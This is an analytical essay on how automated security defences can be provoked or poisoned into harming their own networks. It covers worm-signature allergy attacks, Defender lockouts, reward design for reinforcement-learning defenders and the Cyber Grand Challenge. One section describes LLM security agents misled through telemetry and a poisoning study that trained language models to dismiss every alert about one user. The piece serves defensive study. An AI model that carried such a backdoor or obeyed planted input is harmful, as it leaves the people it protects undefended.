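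A familiar example is the rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords. It stops attackers from guessing thousands of passwords. It also lets anyone who knows a colleague's username lock that colleague out by entering five wrong passwords, even when the software works as designed.

The usual measures of a detector's quality do not account for an adversary who causes false positives on purpose. The base-rate calculation assumes that false positives fall on harmless events at random. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 looks excellent by that measure, but an adversary who discovers which kind of event it flags can produce that event repeatedly. This is also easier than an ordinary intrusion, because the adversary is trying to trigger the detector and does not have to evade it.

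Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues explain in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* that outsiders who know a detector's signatures can overload it with traffic made to match them, and that commercial vendors usually keep their signatures private to prevent this. Secrecy helps much less if the software writes its own signatures from the traffic it receives, because outsiders can then influence what the signatures contain.

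### The allergy attack

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. By the early 2000s worms could spread faster than people could respond, so researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically. Most of these systems first set aside traffic that looked suspicious, such as traffic from a computer that had been trying many addresses at random, as worms do. They then made signatures from strings that kept recurring in that traffic, and a filter at the edge of the network blocked incoming traffic that contained them.

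Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an outsider could make such a system block legitimate traffic. The title compares this to an allergy, in which the immune system attacks something harmless, such as pollen. Other researchers had mentioned the danger in passing or in theory, but Chung and Mok had found no earlier demonstration on a real system.

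The first stage may judge traffic by how the sender behaves, while the second builds the signature from what the traffic contains, so the system can build a signature from ordinary content sent by a suspicious sender. If the recurring string is part of a request for a company's home page, the signature will match requests for that page, and the filter will block the company's customers.

Chung and Mok tested this on Autograph, one of the few such systems they could obtain, using requests for three pages on their university department's website. Autograph kept a blacklist of strings from normal traffic and would not write signatures for them. To make the test harder, they first filled the blacklist with strings from requests for the three pages and for five related ones. This did not protect the pages, because Autograph had cut the normal requests into pieces and blacklisted the pieces, so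 a string that ran across a cut matched none of them.

The experiment consisted of ten rounds for each combination of settings. Wherever the settings allowed a signature, at least eight of the ten rounds produced one, and a single signature was enough to block a page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then Microsoft's browser, without affecting users of other browsers. The block would have lasted until somebody found and removed the signature, whereas a flood of junk traffic stops doing harm when the attacker stops sending it.

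In their experiment, Chung and Mok replayed recorded traffic to Autograph instead of attacking a live network, and the recording left out the constant random scanning found on the internet. They expected that using more computers would overcome interference from this scanning, but they did not test it. They assessed eight other systems from their published algorithms, and judged most of those they discussed to be vulnerable.

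Autograph was a research system, not a commercial product, and it was doing the job its designers intended. But it adapted, an adversary steered it, it could act without approval, and it did lasting harm to its own side. None of the update failures at McAfee, Microsoft or CrowdStrike had all four features, because people wrote those rules and no adversary steered them.

### The dispute over checking against normal traffic

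One fix is to compare each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. The designers of EarlyBird, another signature-writing system, had suggested this before Chung and Mok ran their test. Chung and Mok's first objection was that the check needs too much time and computing power. Published tests of a system called Polygraph used five days of web traffic as the sample, and writing signatures for a fairly small set of suspicious traffic took "under ten minutes", which is too slow against a fast worm. Storage and computing power have become far cheaper since 2006, so this objection is weaker now.

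Their other objection has held up better. A stored sample contains only past traffic, but many web addresses follow a pattern, so an outsider can predict future ones. News sites put the date in the address, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence. A signature that matches next month's bulletin matches nothing in the sample, so it passes the check. When Microsoft publishes the bulletin, the filter stops administrators from reading about the flaw they need to fix.

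This defeats any system that, in Chung and Mok's words, checks signatures "only when they are generated". A system that rechecked its signatures against new traffic every day would detect that one of them had suddenly blocked 5,000 requests for a new page. But it would still have to determine whether those requests came from 5,000 readers or 5,000 copies of a worm, and the filter would have blocked them before anyone could see what they did. Mail filters that learn from their own blocked messages have the same problem.

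A year later the two researchers published *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007), which argues that checking against a sample fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics, and that these are common in practice. It presents two new attacks that such a check cannot stop, and tests them on Polygraph and Hamsa, a newer system whose designers had promised "provable attack resilience" in the title of their paper. To estimate the damage, Chung and Mok used a measure based on PageRank, Google's method of rating a web page by the links that lead to it, so that blocking an important page counts for more than blocking an obscure one. They concluded that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the CNN, Amazon and Google websites.

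If a filter blocked every request, staff would notice within minutes and start looking for the cause. If it blocked only 10%, most people would reload the page and blame the connection, so an adversary who wanted the harm to last might prefer the lower rate.

Researchers had proposed two other fixes. Several networks could compare their candidate signatures and keep only those that none of them found harmful, but an adversary could attack all the networks at once. A person could approve each signature, but this would lose the speed that automation was meant to provide. Chung and Mok also predicted from experience that administrators who had to approve every signature would turn the system off.

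The most promising answer Chung and Mok found was a different kind of signature, used by a system called Vigilante. Vigilante watches the program under attack, waits until an input tries to take control of it, and replays the attack in isolation. It then works out which properties of the input made the attack succeed, and its signature blocks only inputs with those properties. A request for a home page never takes control of the program, so it cannot lead to a signature. Chung and Mok based this assessment on Vigilante's published design and did not test it.

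Accurate detection alone would not have been enough. TaintCheck, another system, also caught only real attacks, but its designers proposed using part of a value from the attack as the signature without checking whether that value made the attack work. An adversary could therefore launch a real but unsuccessful attack containing a piece of ordinary traffic, and TaintCheck would block that traffic from then on. This is harder and riskier than deceiving Autograph, since the adversary has to attempt an actual break-in. The disadvantage of Vigilante's approach is that the defence has to run alongside the program it protects, while a filter at the edge of the network can cover thousands of computers without knowing what runs on them.

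### Noise injection against Polygraph

Some worms change most of their code each time they copy themselves, so no long string stays the same. Polygraph looked for the few bytes such a worm cannot change because the attack depends on them. Its designers expected some harmless traffic to be mistaken for suspicious traffic, and reported that Polygraph could cope even if 80% of the suspicious traffic was harmless.

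*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that supplies the noise itself. Each copy travels with one or two decoys that closely resemble it but lack the bytes that do the damage. Polygraph sets aside the worm and its decoys together. One decoy per copy makes 50% noise, well below the level Polygraph was supposed to tolerate.

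Two of Polygraph's three types of signature list strings that a request must contain, in any order for one type and in a fixed order for the other. Before writing these signatures, Polygraph grouped similar requests to separate the worm from the noise. Each copy of the worm had more in common with its own decoy than with other copies, so Polygraph tended to group each copy with its decoy and miss the bytes that all the copies shared.

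The third type gives each string *t* a score:

*λ*(*t*) = log(share of suspicious requests containing *t* / share of normal requests containing *t*)

Polygraph adds up the scores of all the strings it finds in a request and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. In the tests, the worm's two unchangeable bytes appeared in only 7 of 100,459 normal requests. With one decoy for each copy of the worm, they appeared in half of the suspicious requests, which gives them a score of about 8.9. A harmless phrase that appears in half of the suspicious requests and 12% of the normal ones scores only about 1.4.

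A single harmless phrase therefore cannot outweigh the worm's bytes if it is counted once. But Polygraph also counted overlapping fragments of the same phrase, adding their scores as if each were separate evidence. Seven fragments that score 1.4 each add up to 9.8. A normal request that contains the phrase can then score higher than the worm, in which case no threshold will block the worm and let the request through.

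Perdisci and colleagues could not obtain Polygraph, so they wrote their own version from its published description. They used ten simulated copies of a worm and phrases common in real web traffic, including the name of an early version of the Firefox browser. With one decoy per copy, the highest threshold that caught any copies of the worm also blocked 11.74% of normal requests.

They then tried to defeat all three types at once. They counted a run as a success if neither of the first two types produced a signature that matched the worm, and the third blocked more than 1% of normal requests while it could still detect the worm. The table gives the share of successful runs for two pairs of phrases.

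| Type of signature | First pair, one decoy | First pair, two decoys | Second pair, one decoy | Second pair, two decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings in any order | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Strings in a fixed order | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Scores | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The first pair had 45 runs and the second only 20, so the differences between the pairs may not mean much. Polygraph still produced a useful signature in more than half of the runs with one decoy, but it usually failed with two.

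Unlike the allergy attack, which is meant to block legitimate traffic, this attack was meant to protect the worm. But an operator who relied on the scores would have had to choose between letting the worm in and turning away nearly 12% of normal requests, mostly those that happened to contain the chosen phrases.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about claims that a system tolerates a certain percentage of bad data. Polygraph's designers measured its 80% tolerance using noise that was not designed to mislead it. Poisoning works with much less bad data because the adversary chooses each item for its effect, as in the warfarin experiment.

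Perdisci and colleagues considered two repairs to Polygraph. The first was to filter out the phrases that the decoys used, but an adversary has a very large number of phrases to choose from and can keep changing them, and the filter might also discard useful signatures. The second was to count each part of a request only once, to prevent double counting. They thought an adversary who chose several phrases carefully might still succeed, but would probably cause fewer false positives. In their view, the lasting fix was to keep decoys out of the suspicious traffic by combining observations from the network and from the computers under attack. Chung and Mok liked Vigilante for a similar reason.

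### Provoking a lockout

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Defender would be able to isolate devices automatically as part of its attack disruption, and a preview is available. Isolation cuts a workstation off from nearly everything except the security services that manage it. Microsoft says that Defender does this only on a high-confidence verdict, with the threshold kept at 99% precision. At that precision, about one isolation in a hundred would hit a healthy device.

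That same month, the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published a student's study of how an attacker could use such a system. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attacker who acts in ways meant to push an automated defence past its confidence threshold, so that it shuts out the company's own staff.

Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder working by hand through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Nobody could then use the domain, the group of accounts and computers that the administrator managed.

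Defender's verdict was arguably correct, because somebody really was behaving like an intruder. The damage came from the scale of the response. The lockout would not count as a false positive, so even 100% precision would not prevent this kind of harm. The test differs from the allergy attack, in which the filter blocks people who have done nothing suspicious.

The study is good evidence that such a lockout can happen, but weak evidence of how far one would spread. An intruder who has reached several of 18 accounts has reached much of the network, and disabling all of them might be defensible. In a company with 18,000 accounts, the lockouts might stop at the ones the intruder had used. The test involved commercial software, an adversary, authority to act without approval, and harm that the administrator could not undo from the disabled account. It did not involve a new use, and nothing suggests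 that Defender learned anything during the attack.

An intruder can benefit from a mass lockout even though it reveals the break-in, which most thieves would rather hide. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that if a company leaves these features unconfigured, attackers can delay its response by disrupting administrators' accounts. Other attackers may cause a lockout simply to stop a business from working.

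Microsoft declined to comment on the study. It recommends leaving attack disruption on, and says customers can exclude particular users or devices and reverse any action. This is probably good advice for most companies, since real intrusions are far better documented than provoked lockouts. But both safeguards are weaker against deliberate provocation than against accidents. An excluded administrator account is safe from the lockout, but it is also the account an intruder would most like to take over. Reversing an action requires somebody who can still log in, so a company needs at least one emergency account that the defence cannot disable and that nobody uses for daily work.

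*BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a design for autonomous cyber defence, describes the difficulty of responding when an intruder steals the password for the account a company would use to recover its domain. Services and scheduled tasks across the network may also store that password. Nobody can reliably list them all in advance, so an automated system cannot safely reset the password and can only restrict the account. If it lifts the restriction too early, the intruder can come back with the stolen password, but the restriction disrupts the company's own work for as long as it lasts.

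Automated defences are starting to act earlier. Microsoft has added predictive shielding, which can restrict accounts when Defender detects strong signs of password theft on a device, before anybody has misused those accounts. This helps against an intruder who moves quickly, but *BlueSTAR* notes that acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, which can harm legitimate work. Weaker evidence should also be easier for an adversary to fake.

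Some precautions against accidents may even give an adversary another means of attack. *SecODD* (2026) discusses an agent that mistakes an approved bulk transfer of files for ransomware and isolates an important server. It recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the agent acts, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms about the same kind of machine. The first rule would make the agent harder to provoke. The second makes sense for honest mistakes, but an adversary who could cause enough false alarms could use it to switch off the defence before the real attack.

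### Language models that judge alerts

Companies increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort security alerts and investigate incidents. Outsiders write some of the text these models read, which gives adversaries a new way to influence them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that misleading telemetry, the measurements and logs that computers produce, steered AI agents into compromising the systems they were managing. Cleaning the telemetry first blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that AI agents that review code for security have also been open to manipulation through the code they review.

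*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) proposes restricting an agent to a fixed list of checked actions, which prevents a misled model from running a harmful command that is not on the list. If the list includes disabling accounts, however, an attacker could still trigger the lockout of a legitimate user.

An adversary can also tamper with the model before a company installs it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that protects critical infrastructure and has to keep most of its data on its own computers. About 90% of its alerts need no further investigation, so it uses a freely available language model to sort them. The team later switches to a version that somebody else has trained further, because it scores better on a security benchmark. Whoever did the extra training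 taught the model to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice.

To test this, Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. They wrote another 200 malicious alerts about Alice, labelled them harmless, and used half for training and half for testing. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and Qwen3 with 4 billion, each with and without the false labels.

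| Version of the model | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on correct labels | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Trained with false labels added | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a great improvement while hiding a complete blind spot. That is plausible, but their figures are also consistent with the poisoned models calling every alert harmless. Before the extra training, the Qwen model never called any of Alice's alerts harmless. If it called every other alert malicious too, its 17.3% accuracy would be the share of malicious alerts in the test set. A model that called everything harmless would then score 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored.

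The poisoned models may therefore have learned to dismiss every alert. The paper gives no separate figure for malicious alerts about other users, so readers can't tell whether the blind spot was specific to Alice. If the models did dismiss everything, the false labels still ruined them, but a team would discover this as soon as it tried a few known attacks, whereas a blind spot for one user could stay hidden for years.

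Other research gives more reason to worry about targeted poisoning. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who showed that hidden behaviour of this sort can survive later safety training. So a company cannot assume that a few bad documents will have no effect among billions of good ones, or that further training on clean data will repair the model.

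A model that dismisses alerts leaves its owner undefended, but one with the opposite bias could harm its owner directly. If somebody labelled Alice's harmless activity as malicious, and the company let the model suspend accounts, it might lock her out whenever she came to work. Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test this. They recommend considering the reputation of a model's supplier and assessing the risks before connecting a model to automated decisions, and they warn that ordinary security tests may miss even a strong bias. A simple extra test would be to take alerts with known answers, change only the user's name, and check whether the verdicts change. That would expose a bias tied to a name, but not one tied to a trigger the testers hadn't thought of.

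### How often this happens outside laboratories

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computer systems, found one direct test of misleading telemetry in that setting. Much of the other evidence about attacks came from agents built for other work. The survey does not estimate how safe network and system agents are in live use.

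The chatbot Tay is still the clearest public example of an adversary deliberately changing a live system by influencing what it learns. People almost certainly also use simpler attacks, such as entering wrong passwords to lock someone else out of an account, but firms have little reason to publish such cases.

Enriquez saw a live incident in the spring of 2025 that shows how a provoked lockout might look from inside a company. A user fell for a phishing message and entered a password on a malicious website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts mistook these actions for an intruder spreading through the network, and called in the security leadership before they found the cause. The phisher presumably wanted the password and did not mean to provoke the lockout.

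Adversaries can also cause this kind of harm without meaning to, as probably happened with the spammers who imitated Adobe's emails and the thief whose use of DigiCert's certificates prompted Microsoft's faulty rule.

Deliberate cases are probably uncommon, because most criminals want money, and an intruder who can set off a company-wide lockout can often steal data or encrypt files instead. Poisoning a system that learns is also slow for an attacker who cannot see what it has learned. But saboteurs and hostile states have other aims, and Chung and Mok wrote in 2006 that designers of military systems were already seriously concerned about adversaries corrupting what their systems learned.

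Companies probably also miss some of the cases that do occur. A provoked lockout looks like an ordinary false positive, and an operator who finds the faulty signature or oversensitive model will probably fix it and stop investigating. To find out whether somebody caused the error on purpose, investigators need the input that triggered the action and, for a system that learns, the data from which it learned the rule it applied. A company that keeps only a list of blocked accounts cannot determine this afterwards.

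## How scoring rules can teach a defender to damage its own network

An adversary has to make an effort to teach a defence the wrong lesson, but the people who build the defence can do so by accident if they train it by reinforcement learning with a badly chosen reward function. If the reward function leaves out a kind of harm to the defender's own side, nothing in the training discourages that harm.

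Researchers like the method because nobody has to write down the right response to every attack in advance. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects practical advice from 25 specialists in universities, companies and government who met online in November 2025. Much of the advice is about how to choose the score.

### Network defence as a game with a score

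At each step of the game, the network is in some state, which includes what every machine is running and which machines an intruder controls. The defender sees only part of this state, such as which machines have raised alerts. It chooses an action, such as scanning a machine, isolating it, or wiping it and restoring it from a clean copy. The network then moves to a new state, which depends on that action and on what the attacker and ordinary users did. The defender receives a reward, a single number that may be negative.

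The rule that links what the defender sees to what it does is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A learner makes a great many mistakes, so researchers train it in a simulator and not on a network that people use.

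Hicks and colleagues give a typical set of scores: −2 when an intruder has compromised a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for not intervening. The penalty for a break-in is larger than the penalty for a repair, and the small bonus discourages needless intervention. What the defender learns from these scores depends on how long a break-in lasts.

Suppose that an intruder who gets into a machine stays for ten steps unless the defender restores it, and costs 2 points at each step. Ignoring the discount, that is 20 points. Restoring costs 1 point and gives up the bonus of 0.1. If *p* is the chance that an intruder is on the machine, restoring pays when

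20*p* > 1.1

which means whenever *p* is above 5.5%. A defender that restored 100 machines, each with a 6% chance of harbouring an intruder, would wipe about 94 healthy machines to clean six, and would come out 10 points ahead.

Nothing in that sum records the lost work of the 94 users, unless the charge of 1 point is meant to cover it. If so, the charge is the same for a receptionist's laptop and for the server that holds a hospital's patient records. The threshold moves with the charge:

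| Points charged for restoring | Restoring pays if suspicion is above | Healthy machines per 100 restored at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5% | about 95 |
| 3 | 15.5% | about 85 |
| 10 | 50.5% | about 50 |

An administrator who set an antivirus program to delete anything with a 5.5% chance of being malware would know the threshold, and colleagues could object to it. Here, nobody chose the threshold. It follows from three scores and the length of a typical break-in, and the trained program doesn't display it.

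### What designers charge for disruption

Many researchers use a contest scenario called CAGE 2, which runs in a simulator named CybORG. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give its reward at each step as

−0.1 × (compromised ordinary machines − 1) − (compromised servers) − (1 if the defender restored a machine) − (10 if the attacker disrupted a service)

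The best possible score is 0. Restoring a machine interrupts its service for one step, so the penalty for a restore does reflect disruption in this scenario, but it is the same for every machine. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that one restore lowers the score as much as leaving an intruder on an office computer for ten steps. A defender trained on this score mostly leaves office computers alone and restores the machines behind them, although the attacker has to pass through the office computers to reach anything important.

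Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator developed for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), includes an example reward that deducts 1 point for restoring a machine, 8 for adding a decoy machine and 10 for isolating a machine, and adds half a point for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these numbers. Many users would rather spend ten minutes offline than have their computer wiped and restored, yet the penalty for isolation is ten times larger.

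Other designers tie the penalty more closely to the harm. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) added isolation to CybORG, along with a penalty for the disruption it causes. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), the penalty for switching off a program equals the value assigned to that machine's availability. The penalty for restricting its connections is half as large, because its user can still work within the local part of the network. Somebody still has to assign those values, which will be hard for a company that has never listed which of its machines matter most.

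### Simulators without ordinary users

A penalty for disruption has little effect if the simulation has no users. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn policies that stop attacks but "significantly disrupt normal traffic". All activity in such a simulation comes from the attacker or the defender, so blocking everything has no downside and any login is a sign of a break-in. The defender never encounters legitimate activity such as an administrator logging in to 500 computers in an hour.

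Users also make the evidence less reliable. In the test network behind *The MAL Simulator*, the false alarm rate for each kind of attack step was about 3.3% with simulated users running and 1.7% without them. The defenders trained with a rate of either zero or 1%, so even the harder version had fewer false alarms than the network it was modelled on.

A learner may still harm its own network even when its reward counts that harm. The reward in *Ask the Expert* (2026) includes unnecessary disruption of harmless services. The paper reports that hidden penalties obscure the value of each immediate action, and that crude agents respond by either hesitating while an intruder moves through the network or blindly disrupting critical services. This is probably because the learner receives one number for everything that happened in a step and can't easily tell which earlier action was responsible.

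### Simple rewards against elaborate ones

Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found that simpler scores often produced better defenders. Adding more terms to the score is a natural response to these problems, but it may not help.

The researchers compared defenders trained on different scores using a measure that did not depend on any of those scores: the largest number of machines the attacker controlled at any moment during a step. Ordinary scoring counts only the machines compromised at the end of the step, so it leaves out any that the attacker seizes and the defender restores within the same step.

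The tests used Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with 13 machines. For each setting, 25 defenders were trained separately, and each was tested on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, the elaborate reward subtracted a point for every compromised machine and applied small penalties for the defender's actions. One simple reward gave a point whenever no machine was compromised, and nothing otherwise. A two-sided version also subtracted a point when the attacker controlled everything. Neither simple reward penalized restoring a machine.

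Averaged over all network sizes in Yawning Titan, the attacker held 2.00 machines against defenders trained on the two-sided reward and 6.21 against those trained on the elaborate one. In MiniCAGE, where the elaborate reward was the standard CAGE 2 score, the difference was much smaller, at 1.35 versus 1.41.

The paper concludes that defenders trained with simple rewards can also learn to use disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. This holds for MiniCAGE but only partly for Yawning Titan, where the result depended on who moved first in each step. The table shows the average number of restores per 100-step episode.

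| Setting | Simple reward | Two-sided reward | Elaborate reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yawning Titan, attacker moves first | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Yawning Titan, defender moves first | 0.6 | 33 | 41 |
| Yawning Titan, random order | 59 | 74 | 81 |
| MiniCAGE | 66 | 75 | 86 |

When the attacker moved first, the defenders with simple rewards restored a machine at every step, which was the best possible policy by the researchers' measure. But the simulated attacker did nothing in 10% of steps, so about ten of every 100 restores must have wiped a machine that nobody had touched. The defender couldn't tell which restores were unnecessary, and its score didn't penalize them. When the defender moved first, it could place decoys before an attack, and it then hardly ever needed to restore anything. This is a reason to give a defender at least one effective action that does no harm, which may matter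 as much as the score.

In MiniCAGE, an average episode under the simple reward included 66 restores, 63 of them on the network's five staff computers, so each of those was wiped about 13 times. That would be a wipe about every eight days if a step lasted a day, but if a step lasted a minute, the wipes would come about every eight minutes and nobody could work. Bates and colleagues consider this policy better aligned with the goals of network security because it keeps the intruder among the machines with the fewest privileges. That is a reasonable argument, but they measure compromised machines, which leaves out the interruptions to staff.

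The simple rewards had another drawback in MiniCAGE. The attacker was trying to reach the operational server, and disrupted it 0.03 times per episode against defenders trained on the standard score, 0.28 times against those trained on the simple reward, and 2.56 times against those trained on the two-sided reward, even though that reward penalises such disruption. The standard score takes off 10 points for each disruption, and defenders trained on it allowed a lot of damage elsewhere to avoid one. Intruders gained high-level access to the office's more important machines 21.80 times per episode under the standard score and 1.31 times under the simple reward. The researchers suspect that the standard score may teach a defender to sacrifice those machines and keep the attacker stuck near its target. They call this untenable on a real network, though the operator of a power station might still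 prefer it.

A score that penalised only the worst outcome did badly in both simulators. As the defender improved, that outcome became rarer, so the defender received fewer and fewer penalties to learn from. If a hospital penalised its defender only for taking every ward offline, the defender would probably learn little about the harm of locking out a single nurse.

A simple score could still take users into account by giving one point for each step in which no intruder controls a machine and every legitimate request succeeds. The experiments did not include such a rule, and it might be hard to learn from if some request fails at almost every step. But it would remove the need to decide how many wiped laptops are as bad as one compromised server.

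### Changing priorities after training

Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained defender alone and adjust its choices while it is running. A separate program rates how well each possible action protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of certain key servers. The final policy is a mixture,

*π* = (1 − *α*)*π*₁ + *απ*₂

where *π*₁ is the trained policy, *π*₂ favours the actions with good ratings, and *α* runs from 0 to 1. Operators can change their priorities without training the defender again, and an adaptive version varies *α* during an attack. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, while writing the same priorities into the training reward failed on the larger ones.

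This addresses a weakness, because an organisation's priorities change between a quiet Sunday and the last day of the tax year. But the availability rating counts attacks on key servers that the defender prevented or repaired, and does not directly measure interruptions the defender causes. Giving availability a higher priority could therefore still leave staff waiting for machines to be restored.

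### The Cyber Grand Challenge, August 2016

The best-documented case of an automated defender damaging its own services comes from a contest in which teams built their systems around the scoring rule. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven automated systems competed over 96 rounds, which took about nine hours according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The rules allowed no human intervention. Every system received the same flawed programs, ran them as services, attacked its rivals' copies and patched its own.

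Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how the organisers designed the score. They knew that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they had to reward keeping the service working. For each service in each round, the score was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and depended on how many tests the service passed and how much extra memory and time it used. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the team successfully attacked. Because the organisers multiplied the three, a broken service scored nothing however secure it was. Installing a patch also took the service offline for a round, to reflect how rarely real organisations tolerate downtime.

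Leaving a service alone therefore earned 2 points a round if nobody broke in and 1 if somebody did. Patching it in advance gave up 2 points, then saved 1 point for each round in which rivals would otherwise have broken in. Assuming every patch works perfectly, if rivals would eventually break into 70% of unpatched services, patching everything beats never patching when the attacks would last at least about three rounds on average. If rivals would break into only 24%, the attacks would have to last more than eight rounds on average.

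Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected rivals to break into about 70% of the programs, based on how many had crashed in the qualifying round. In the final, rivals broke into 20 of 82, or 24%. The team admits in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that patching everything was one of the worst strategies it could have chosen. Its system, Mechanical Phish, lost around 17,000 points to downtime after patches.

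Some of the patches also did damage. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it too much, so the team dropped its final check. In the contest, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down. Then, in round 39, it patched one more service, and the measured performance of all the services it had already patched fell sharply. Mechanical Phish had a rule to withdraw any patch whose service performed badly, so it withdrew all those patches, which took the services offline again and reopened the flaws.

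The team attributes the drop to interference between the contest's performance measurements. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team whose system removed good patches because an unrelated service of its own was overloading the shared computer. On either account, the rule was reasonable for one slow service but failed when something other than the patches slowed many services at once.

Another system made the opposite mistake by never replacing a service twice, so it left a patch in place even after the organisers' feedback showed that the service had stopped working. Its team had removed the code for handling poor availability at the last minute. According to the trade publication TechBeacon, the system Rubeus finished fourth because a patch damaged the performance of what it was protecting.

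Teams also responded to the score in other ways the organisers had not wanted. The organisers had padded each small program with useless data and calculations, so that a modest patch would not look like a huge increase in memory or running time. Teams could strip out the padding and use the freed memory and time for general-purpose defences instead of repairing the flaw. Several teams put back doors into their own patched programs, in case a rival copied them. One team wrote attacks that left a rival's computer running in an endless loop, which could also make the rival's other services less available.

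### The score for doing nothing

After the contest, Team Shellphish recalculated what its system would have scored with other strategies.

| Strategy | Points | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, and patch every service once (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack, and patch each service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

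Third place was worth $750,000. The calculation assumes that once an attack had worked against any team, it would also have worked against the idle system from then on. It may miss attacks that rivals never launched because everybody had patched against them, though the team doubts there were many. It also appears to leave the rivals' scores unchanged, although more of their attacks would have succeeded against an unpatched opponent. The idle system led Mechanical Phish by only 1,226 points, so the order of those two is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that an idle system would have finished in or near the middle of the field.

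Patching can still be worthwhile. In the qualifying round, the organisers attacked every program using flaws they had planted, and a system that changed nothing scored zero. In the final, only the competitors' attacks counted, and most flaws went unexploited. A company cares both whether a weakness exists, which the first rule measured, and whether anyone exploits it, which the second measured. A defender trained on only one of these rules will patch too much or too little.

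Price and colleagues advise contest designers to work out what a team that did nothing would score. The same test would be useful for any automated defender a company is considering buying. If the defender can't clearly beat doing nothing once lost working hours are counted, its successes against attackers may not be worth having.

*SoK* (2026) describes DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), in which systems built on large language models patched real open-source software. Newer systems still break things while defending them. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, each defending one machine and attacking an identical one. Of the 46 defenders, 25 repaired at least one weakness, but only 11 did so while keeping all services fully available. Some outages came from unrelated mistakes, such as breaking the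 remote login settings.

The most common result was a draw in which both teams kept everything running and captured nothing. In one such match, neither defender found a weakness, and both received full marks for availability. In a different match, a team lost three quarters of its availability points but still won because it captured the maximum from its opponent. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so the success rates are out of date, but the effect of the scoring rule doesn't depend on the model.

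The choice of test matters for stronger agents too. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. Counting a patch as correct whenever it blocked the original attack overstated the number of correct patches by a factor of 1.83. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, blocked the original attack in 96.2% of tasks but passed every check in only 42.3%. Training an agent only on whether its patches block the original attack would reward patches that do so but leave the program faulty in some other way.

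### What simulations cannot show

Nearly all the evidence about defenders trained by reinforcement learning comes from simulators, which leave out many of the factors that would determine how much harm a defender does on a live network.

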